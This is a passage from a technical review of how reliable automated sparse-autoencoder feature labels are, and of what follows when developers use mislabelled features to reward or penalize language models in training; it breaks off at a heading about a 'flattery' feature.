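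The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. It is 4% if only false labels count, 18% if labels with the wrong scope also count, and 32% if labels that miss an effect on output are added. Including labels that are correct but hard to read raises it to 38%.

The pipeline's design also causes failures on the fifth requirement. Delphi doesn't show the explainer which words a feature promotes, so the explainer could meet this requirement only by guessing. The seven failures are real gaps in the labels, but a more capable explainer with the same evidence would probably not fix most of them.

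The audit covers only fifty features from one layer of one small model. If they were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%, and the rate of false labels from 1% to 13%. The researchers judged the labels themselves and did not report how often independent judges would agree. They also did not choose features because their labels sounded worth rewarding. Features that people find by searching for a rare concept probably have wrong labels more often.

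Starting with feature 0 probably did little harm in this autoencoder. It would matter more in Gemma Scope 2, Google's newer collection, where the training method prioritises low-numbered features. *SAEVerbalizer* includes a model that writes labels from a feature's direction, without reading any activating text. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 80.5% of low-numbered features but only 56.1% of features from the whole range, although both groups had passed the same strict quality filter. An audit of the first 50 features in Gemma Scope 2 would probably make the labels look more reliable than they are.

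*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines cases in which a trained explainer's description of a feature seemed not to match the existing automated label. It attributes 43.5% of these mismatches to a poor existing label and 27% to a poor description from the trained explainer. Another 18% involved features active too rarely to characterize well, and in 11% the model judging the match made a mistake. These are shares of apparent mismatches, so they don't give the proportion of all labels that are wrong, but they do show that automated labels are an unreliable standard for checking other descriptions.

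### Which errors would mislead someone choosing a reward?

An unclear label mostly wastes the reader's time. The label for feature 44 has 89 words about weekdays and time ranges, but a reader can still tell roughly what rewarding that feature would encourage. The main risk is that readers skip over a useful feature.

A false label can do more harm, but only if somebody acts on it, and few developers would reward "short substrings". Feature 6's label is wrong in a more worrying way. Delphi described the feature as active on the preposition "on", but it responds to nouns related to television. The two often appear together, as in "on television", which may explain the confusion. A developer who read that label would take the feature for harmless grammar. If a feature for some unwanted behaviour had a label that sounded equally harmless, developers looking for behaviours to penalize would miss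 it.

Labels with the wrong scope are probably the most dangerous of the four groups, because they are close enough to the truth to pass a quick check. The "web development" label on the Dart feature was one. They were also common, at seven in 50.

If a label omits a feature's effect on the model's output, how much that matters depends on the training method. A developer who uses the feature only to find and remove training examples needs to know which texts activate it. Steering with the feature, or deleting it from the activations during training, changes what the model is likely to write next, so a developer who does either needs to know which words the feature promotes.

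### Features that are about the next word

A language model's activations help it predict the next token, so a feature's effect on the output can matter more than the text that activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on such features. One is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it made the model produce more text about war. Together, the activating text and the output suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer that saw only the activating text could reasonably label the feature "business competition" and would have no reason to mention war.

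Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe two cheap ways to see the output side. The first, VocabProj, uses the matrix $W_U$ that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the feature's direction, then

$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

gives one number per token, where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step before it makes a prediction. The highest numbers belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses. An explainer reads the top and bottom 50 and writes a label. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no text at all, but it treats the feature as if it acted directly on the prediction, ignoring the layers in between.

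The second method, TokenChange, includes those layers. The researchers run the model on 32 short random prompts, set the feature to a high value, and list the tokens whose scores change most. An explainer then writes a label from that list.

Researchers tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model being studied generated text, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge which of the three sets of text matched the label. A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

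On features from Gemma 2 2B's main activations, labels based on activating text passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. They passed the input test 56.6% of the time, which is still poor for such an easy test. For more than two-fifths of the features, sentences written to fit the label activated the feature no more than neutral sentences did. Showing the explainer both the activating text and the TokenChange list raised the pass rates to 67.0% on input and 61.9% on output, so some of the failures came from the evidence the explainer was given.

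The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using labels that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the labels were similar. In 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in another 23% the two described different parts of one pattern. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper, describes one such feature, which is active on words such as "Inauguration" and "Election" and promotes "day" and "year". It probably completes phrases like "election year". In the remaining 13% the two labels had no clear relation.

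That figure is close to the 14% of audited features that Parkhamchuk and Payne classed as output-centric. But the two numbers measure different things, and neither is likely to hold for a whole model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how features' roles change with depth, using 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Their input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. Their output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens after a neutral prompt.

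Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in roughly the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. Layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, is in that last third, so an audit of an early layer would probably find fewer output-centric features.

A feature's effect can be very different from the text that activates it, as two examples from Arad and colleagues' study show. A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", and steering with it made the model write fluently about a girl's hair, yet none of the tokens that activated it most strongly were among the words it promotes. A feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were finishing the phrase "primary school". The label "the word primary" would accurately describe what activates the layer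 8 feature, but a developer who steered with that feature would get something else.

Liu and Deng (2026) made a larger count in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looking for features that promote a tight group of tokens, such as different spellings of one word. On average, about 24% of Gemma 2 2B's features qualified, with higher shares near the beginning and end of the model than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last.

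These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose using the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so they are more useful for comparing layers than for counting output-centric features. The qualifying features do affect the output, however. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, switching one off usually changed the score of its top token far more than switching off a comparable feature from the same layer did.

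Delphi's label for feature 11 described where the feature is active fairly well, scoring 85.5% on detection, but it left out the feature's effect on the next word. Parkhamchuk and Payne's claim that all current automated methods produce wrong labels for output-centric features is therefore too strong. Both kinds of information may matter for reward shaping. The reward depends on where the feature is active, but a model that learns to write the kind of text that activates the "war" feature will probably also write "trade war" more often.

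### Features that miss texts they should catch

Even a well-worded label can fail if its feature activates inconsistently. A feature may activate on some requests for dangerous help but not on others that are very similar. Rewriting the label can correct its scope, but it can't make the feature activate more reliably. Feature sensitivity is the probability that a feature activates on new texts similar to those that activated it before. In the audit, "sensitivity" refers instead to labels that are too broad or too narrow.

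Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured feature sensitivity without using labels. They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones with the traits those passages share. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, they also gave GPT-4.1-mini the feature's automated label, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

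The study's most detailed results come from an autoencoder with about a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features tested had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's interpretability test, 82, or 6%, were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which these numbers don't support.

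When a new passage fails to activate its feature, the cause usually seems to be the feature rather than bad writing by the language model. People rated 62 such passages without knowing whether they had activated the feature, and judged 79% indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. For three of the eight interpretable features with a sensitivity of zero, however, the cause may be that the new passages began with the target word and so had no earlier context.

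The 6% applies only to the 2,061 features that Tian and colleagues kept from an initial 10,000. They dropped features that were too rare to supply 15 examples from two million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened their example passages. Both kinds may well be less reliable, and they may be exactly the features a developer wants to reward. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, even though the filter removed a larger share of features from the larger ones.

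A high detection score is only weak evidence of high sensitivity. Across the 2,061 features, interpretability and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.24. If a developer penalized a feature with a sensitivity of 0.5, about half of the similar texts would go unpenalized, and the developer could not tell this from an accurate-sounding label.

### Can experts write better labels?

After finding so many failures, Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to write better labels. They built an agent, a language model with tools, that could look at both weak and strong activations, write sentences to test its hypotheses, and steer the model. They also asked interpretability experts to write labels by hand, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the labels for 27 features.

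| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The experts had the most freedom to investigate and got the lowest scores. Either the scoring method underrates careful labels, or the experts' labels were worse.

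Parkhamchuk and Payne favour the first explanation, and feature 1 is their clearest case. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%. Any passage that contains "so far" fits both labels, so a scorer that applied the human label correctly could make extra mistakes only on inactive passages containing "thus far" or "to date", which must be rare in random text. Most of the 38-point drop must therefore come from how the scorer applied the label. It may have read the "and" as requiring both phrases.

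The human label is better for a developer if it is accurate. A developer who penalizes this feature to stop the model from writing "so far" would also penalize "to date", and only the human label indicates this.

Other results fit this explanation. The experts' labels did almost as well as the others on the embedding score, which doesn't require a model to follow a label's conditions. This is modest support, because that score agrees poorly with people's ratings. The experts' labels also averaged only 70% on the five features whose activation is concentrated on a single token, where Delphi's averaged 89.5%. Such features should be easy to describe, so the wording of the labels is a more likely cause than the difficulty of the features.

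But feature 7 is harder to explain away. The human label described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and got 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A merely vague label should score around 50%, so the scorer must have matched this one to inactive passages more often than to active ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the label proved accurate in manual testing, but the post gives no sign that anyone unfamiliar with the feature tried to use it. A developer choosing from a list of labels, like the scorer, has only the words to go on, so a label that makes sense only to someone who has already studied the feature won't help.

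The case for the experts' labels is also somewhat circular, because the experts wrote them to satisfy the five requirements, and Parkhamchuk and Payne call them better because they do. One requirement was to describe the feature's effects on output, which neither detection nor fuzzing measures. The human label for feature 11, that it anticipates a word related to applications, scored 55% on detection. A low score was almost inevitable, since the label gives the scorer little idea of what the activating text looks like.

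Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest, tentatively, that the scores may have a ceiling because many features are too messy for any short label to fit. Some features are clearly harder to label than others. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection for one feature, while the similarly broad "function words in narrative text" scored 39% for another. For the five features whose activation was spread most thinly over different tokens, even the best label averaged only 76.7%.

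But the experts' low scores aren't evidence of a ceiling, and one of the researchers' experiments suggests that Delphi and the agent hadn't reached one. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both. The agent also optimized for its score. On feature 7, it made 45 attempts at rewording its label for a gain of about 2%, without investigating any further. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed output-centric features, because the results didn't raise its score.

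A simple experiment would help most. People who have never seen a feature would get either Delphi's label or the expert's and predict which passages activate the feature, including those that activate it only weakly. If they did better with the experts' labels, the problem would be the scorer. If they also did worse with those labels, the experts' extra knowledge would not help a developer much when put into a short label.

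## What happens when a feature has several meanings, or several features share one label?

In layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a sparse autoencoder has a feature labeled "references to coffee". The feature is active on "coffee", but also on the start of "coffin". In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) suppressed the feature while the model finished a sentence about a funeral, and the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A developer who penalized this feature to stop an assistant from talking about coffee would also discourage the assistant from writing "coffin".

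Features in layers 6 and 19 have exactly the same label as this feature, but behave differently from it and from each other.

### Why features with several meanings survive

Sparse autoencoders often separate meanings that single neurons mix, but their training objective can also favour mixing. An autoencoder can use only a limited number of features per token. If an activation contains more concepts than that, an autoencoder with a separate feature for each concept has to leave some out, which increases its reconstruction error. It can reduce this error by shifting each feature's direction towards concepts that tend to occur with the main one, so that each active feature partly represents several concepts.

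Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrated this on artificial data, where they knew the correct features. The data had 50 concepts, with 11 present at a time on average. An autoencoder that could use 11 features at a time recovered all 50 concepts. When they allowed only five, every feature became a mixture of concepts. This autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built with the correct directions had an error of 4.88, so training would move away from the correct directions even if it started there. Allowing too many features also caused mixing, but many features stayed correct.

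Features also mix in concepts that rarely occur alongside their main concept, but with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature that contains a negative Harry Potter component.

They conclude that most autoencoders in common use allow too few active features. Nobody knows the true number of concepts in a real model's activations, so they estimate the right number of active features from how much the features' directions overlap. On Gemma 2 2B, their estimate matched the setting at which small groups of features worked best as classifiers, which is encouraging but indirect evidence that the estimate is right.

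If this explanation is right, a feature's extra meanings will often be things that commonly appear alongside its main one, which makes them hard to notice. For example, a feature for apologies might also respond to customer complaints, and most of the passages a developer looked at would contain both.

### Strong and weak activations

Explainers that read only the strongest activations may miss a feature's other meanings. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, makes this objection about the feature that Anthropic's researchers named after the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the post, most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives false confidence in the label.

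A reply under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* agrees that strong examples shouldn't determine a feature's label, but argues for weighting activations by strength, because removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. Weighting can change the result a lot. Suppose a feature is active at strength 10 on 20 tokens about the bridge and at strength 1 on 180 tokens about other things. Only 10% of its activations fit the label, but they make up 53% of its total activation strength. The 10% figure applies if a reward counts active tokens, and the 53% figure applies if it sums activation strength.

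Weak activations usually still carry meaning. In the intruder test, where a judge looks for the one passage that doesn't activate the feature, Paulo and Belrose found accuracy up to 20% lower for the weakest tenth of activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% even in the weakest tenth. When the intruder instead came from another part of the same feature's activation range, judges could hardly tell neighbouring tenths apart, but did better the further apart the two parts were. This suggests that a feature's meaning usually changes gradually as activation weakens. A label written from the most strongly activating passages may therefore be roughly right for the middle of the range and misleading for the weakest activations.

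### Giving a feature several labels

One remedy is to write more than one label per feature. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) write five in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They sample 1,000 passages from the 1% with the highest average activation, turn each passage into a vector with an embedding model, and sort the vectors into five groups. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 strongest passages in each group and writes a label. If the five labels are nearly the same, the feature probably has one meaning. OpenAI's earlier work had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it labels about numbers and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

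The researchers score a label by having a language model write text that fits it, then comparing the feature's activation on that text with its activation on control text. A score of 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85, while single labels from Bills and colleagues' method averaged 0.64.

That comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because picking the best of five labels would raise the score even if the labels were bad. When the researchers gave neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The neurons' own five labels also averaged 0.65, about the same as the single labels. So one of the five is usually good, but the other four may not describe real meanings.

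The method did worse on sparse autoencoder features. For Gemma 2's features, the best of five labels averaged 0.54 and all five averaged 0.43, compared with 0.58 for single labels that also used the feature's effect on output. The sampling may partly explain this. Many neurons are active on almost any text, so the top 1% of passages are their strong cases. A sparse feature that is active in 0.1% of passages would supply only about 100 of the 1,000 sampled passages, and it would be inactive in the rest. *SAGE* (2025) instead uses an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, then tests and revises each one against the autoencoder.

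A developer who sees several labels on one feature may notice a second meaning, but the labels don't separate the meanings. The feature still produces one number per token, so rewarding the feature for one meaning also rewards the others. The developer's best response is usually to choose a different feature.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger autoencoders often have several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, where one feature is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the labels include this difference. But if both labels are "words starting with L", a developer who picks only one feature will unknowingly miss the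 words covered by the other.

Absorption is harder to spot. In layer 3 of the same model, feature 6510 appears to be active on words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" correctly. Feature 1085, which is active on variants of "short", activates instead.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{t}$ the direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$. An autoencoder with a clean feature for each direction has to activate both, at a total strength of 2. If it instead learns a feature along $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$, it can activate that one alone, at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second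 has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The general feature learns not to activate whenever the narrow one is active.

Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect in an artificial setting with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then changed the setup so that one concept, present 5% of the time, occurred only with another, present 25% of the time. The feature for the more common concept stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the more common concept's occurrences.

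They also tested whether feature 1085 carries the spelling information by removing it, which sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they first took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their method probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only clear cases where one narrow feature dominates and the general feature is completely inactive.

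General features can also replace narrow ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, and calculate when it pays. Suppose that $k$ related concepts are present together, such as apple, banana and pear, and that each active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single "fruit" feature costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ per concept, where $\alpha$ measures how far each fruit differs from the shared direction. The single feature is cheaper when

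$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three fruits, the threshold is $1.5\alpha^2$. In artificial data, the switch happened within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested.

Autoencoders that arrange features in a hierarchy haven't solved the problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared current designs on images and found that the absorption described here and a softer, continuous form of it still damaged the hierarchies.

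The consequences depend on which kind of absorption has occurred. Penalizing a general "deception" feature may miss the kinds of deception that are common or distinctive enough to have their own features. Or there may be no separate feature for the one kind of deception that someone wants to discourage.

### Features that depend on their surroundings

A feature can also have a single, sensible meaning that applies only in certain contexts. Ronge and colleagues examined a feature in layer 18 labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It does not activate on the word "coffee" alone, but it does activate after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison".

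*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a more extreme case, features that stay active over whole stretches of text. When a language model was shown examples from one context, it wrote specific labels, such as one about science fiction, fantasy and horror. When the examples came from several contexts, it wrote vague labels, such as one about lists of related items. The paper suggests that these features may track whatever the current text is about. If so, a specific label that fits one document is wrong for the next.

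According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the features that were active on the noun alone, although the longer phrase still includes the noun's meaning.

### The same sentences in two scripts

The most careful test of context dependence uses Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert one script into the other without loss, so the language, wording and meaning stay the same. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. For each version, Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts in total. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and two native speakers of each language checked and corrected them.

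Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence. He measured the overlap between two sentences with the Jaccard index, the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either.

| What differs between the two sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English original and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
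| Language, with the same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

If each sentence had 15 active features, an overlap of 0.39 would mean that about eight were shared, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Many features therefore seem to respond to the same meaning in different languages. Ronge and colleagues found a smaller-scale example, a coffee feature in layer 18 that was active on English, German and Japanese passages about coffee.

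Karne then tested the labels of features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described content. A feature labeled "diseases and conditions" should be active on a sentence about infectious diseases in any language. He counted how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
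|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed 30.1% of Serbian sentences on average, about four times the English rate. They missed sentences in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin script. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. At layer 16, there was almost no difference between the scripts.

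The likely explanation is that the model saw different amounts of each kind of text in training. In Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, roughly 40–45% of pages are in English, 6–7% are in Russian, and less than 0.3% are in Serbian, with most of the Serbian probably in Latin script. This is an inference, because Karne doesn't have Gemma's training data.

The fourfold figure comes from the deepest of the four layers. At layer 16, the Serbian rate was only 1.4 times the English one. Karne also chose the features because they were active on English and Russian, which favours those languages, so he says the gaps between languages are upper limits. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, since he used neither to choose features. A "miss" means that the feature was inactive at the last token. It may have been active earlier in the sentence, and a reward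 based on its highest activation anywhere would have reflected that.

Better labelling from the same passages probably wouldn't help much. Labels by Claude Sonnet and by the weaker Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results. The miss rates also didn't change significantly when Karne included the features he had left out because their labels didn't describe content. In a manual check, the labels were largely accurate on the passages that activate the features most. The features cover less than the labels suggest. A developer could describe the gap by testing in several languages, but would still need one or more additional features to close it. Without them, a penalty on a "violent content" feature could work well in English but let much of the same content through in Serbian.

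### Features that disappear when the wording changes

Even in English, Karne's features missed 7–15% of paraphrases. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced such misses to TopK autoencoders keeping only the $k$ highest-scoring features. A feature can therefore drop out because others score higher, even if its own score has hardly changed.

One test of autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on paraphrases. For rare features, defined as those active on 0.5–5% of activations, this sensitivity fell from 0.650 in a small autoencoder with $k=32$ to 0.585 in one four times as wide with $k=128$. For common features, it fell from 0.998 to 0.956.

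To find out whether width or $k$ was responsible, they trained autoencoders with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$. Average sensitivity for rare features fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.497 at $k=128$, but varied by only about two percentage points with width. With a larger $k$, scores near the cut-off are closer together, so a slight change in wording can reorder them. One rare feature ranked 128th, the last place above the cut-off, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

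Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend allowing more active features in most autoencoders to prevent mixing, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments, allowing more made rare features less stable. Neither study measured both effects, so it's unclear whether one setting can avoid both problems.

Huang and colleagues also tried to raise sensitivity by adding a training term that pushes a text's active features above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts they hadn't used to develop the term, sensitivity for rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with little change in reconstruction. A rare feature still fails to activate on nearly half of paraphrases. The added term helped slightly on a Qwen model, where sensitivity was already 0.929, and not at all on Gemma 2 9B.

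The problem therefore varies widely between models. Some of the losses may be legitimate, because a feature for a particular word should stop activating when a paraphrase removes that word. The study also leaves out features active on less than 0.5% of activations, which are too rare to measure reliably this way.

### Many features with one label

Many features can also share one label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted the labels that Marks and colleagues, who developed SHIFT, had written by hand for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", was given to 101 features.

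McCann also measures how far a label narrows down which feature it describes. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722\approx 9.5$ bits of information. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

Features that share a label aren't interchangeable. Notes beside the "plural nouns" labels mention algebra, scientific text, code, and several languages. Some of the features predict a following "are" or "were". A developer who searched for "plural nouns" and took the top result couldn't tell which of these contexts or predictions applied to that feature.

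The 82.1% figure is probably higher than a developer would see in practice. It pools two models and many layers, while someone choosing a reward may work with only one layer. Nearly all the most common labels also concern singular and plural nouns, verbs and pronouns, so the collection focuses on a narrow subject where labels are likely to repeat. Still, features within a single autoencoder can share a label. In one, ten features are labeled "she" and nine are labeled "he".

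Humans wrote all of these labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, because the experts had more time and evidence than an automated explainer gets, but he didn't test this. The evidence from Ronge and colleagues' search is mixed. Across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they found more than 150 features whose machine-written labels mention coffee, but the only exact match they report is "references to coffee", which three features share. Machine labels tend to be longer, which makes identical wording less likely. But "references to coffee and its cultural significance" and "references to cafés and coffee culture" are almost as hard to tell apart as two identical labels.

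### Why detection scores miss the problem

A detection score depends on a feature's label and the passages that activate the feature, but not on any other feature. McCann points out that two features with the same label that are active on the same test passages must get the same score, however high it is.

His proof covers only that exact case. If two "plural nouns" features were active on different parts of ordinary text, the label would fit one better than the other, and detection could reveal the difference because plural nouns are common. Detection is less likely to reveal such differences for rarer subjects. Hardly any random passages mention coffee, so "references to coffee" could score well both for a feature about cafés and for one about coffee beans.

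McCann proposes discrimination scoring to fill this gap. For each feature $f$, the software finds the $k$ features that are most often active on the same text. For each neighbour $g$, it pairs a text where only $f$ is active with one where only $g$ is active, and asks a judge which text fits $f$'s label better. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the neighbours. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score.

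He also suggests an easier correction, dividing the detection score by the number of features with the same label. This would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101. The correction is crude because adding a meaningless word to a label would make it unique and restore the full score.

McCann describes discrimination scoring but does not run it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a similar test, in which some of the passages that don't activate the feature being tested do activate another feature with a similar direction.

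### Five coffee features in one layer

Ronge and colleagues tested the same question in a small experiment on the five features in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that have labels about coffee. For each label, they chose ten words or phrases that should fit it best, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee, and measured all five features on all the words. They rescaled the activations so that a generally stronger feature wouldn't automatically score highest.

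| Words chosen to fit this label | Feature most active on them |
|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Coffee-related experiences |
| Coffee and related terms | Coffee and related terms |
| Coffee-related experiences | Cafés and coffee culture |
| Cafés and coffee culture | Cafés and coffee culture |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | Coffee and related terms |

The feature with the matching label came first in two of the five cases, compared with an average of one for random matching. Isolated words are an unfair test for the wine and coffee feature, which needs a phrase like "cup of" before the word, and ten words per label is a small sample. The researchers also looked for telling examples, so their results don't show how common such confusions are. But anyone choosing among these features by label would be relying on distinctions that are barely reflected in when the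 features activate.

Ronge and colleagues suggest paying less attention to the labels and judging features by what happens when they steer the model. That makes sense for steering, but for a reward it would be more useful to run all five features on the same set of the model's responses and read the responses where the features disagree.

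## How does a wrong label become a wrong training signal?

After a developer picks one of five coffee features by its label, training ignores the label and depends only on how strongly the feature activates.

### What a penalty does to each response

Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the reference model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the same probability for the model in training. With a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training maximizes

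$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the responses the model writes. Both terms are therefore averages over the same responses, and they fit under one logarithm:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into a set of probabilities:

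$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best model is $\pi^*$. Bhalla and colleagues describe $\pi^*$ as an exponential tilt of the reference model, because it multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

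Now suppose a developer subtracts $\lambda z(y)$ from the reward, where $z(y)$ is a feature's activation strength on the response. The best model becomes

$$\pi'(y\mid x)\propto\pi^*(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda z(y)/\beta}$$

If $\lambda=\beta$, a strength of 1 divides a response's weight by 2.7, a strength of 2 by 7.4, and a strength of 3 by 20. The formula depends on $\lambda$ and $\beta$ only through their ratio, and it doesn't include the label. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, so the formula shows which way the penalty pushes the model, but not exactly where the model will end up.

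With preference pairs, a feature's effect on training depends on the difference in its score between the two responses. Bhalla and colleagues add a correction to the DPO objective so that the model learns less from a pair if an unwanted concept already explains the preference. They define the correction for steering and prompting, but it can use a feature's score instead. At the start of training, an ordinary pair updates the model with a relative strength of 0.5. If the chosen response has the higher feature score and the weighted difference is 2, the strength falls to 0.12. If the rejected response has the higher score by the same amount, the strength rises to 0.88. A mislabelled feature therefore changes which examples the model learns from most.

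### A feature labelled "flattery"

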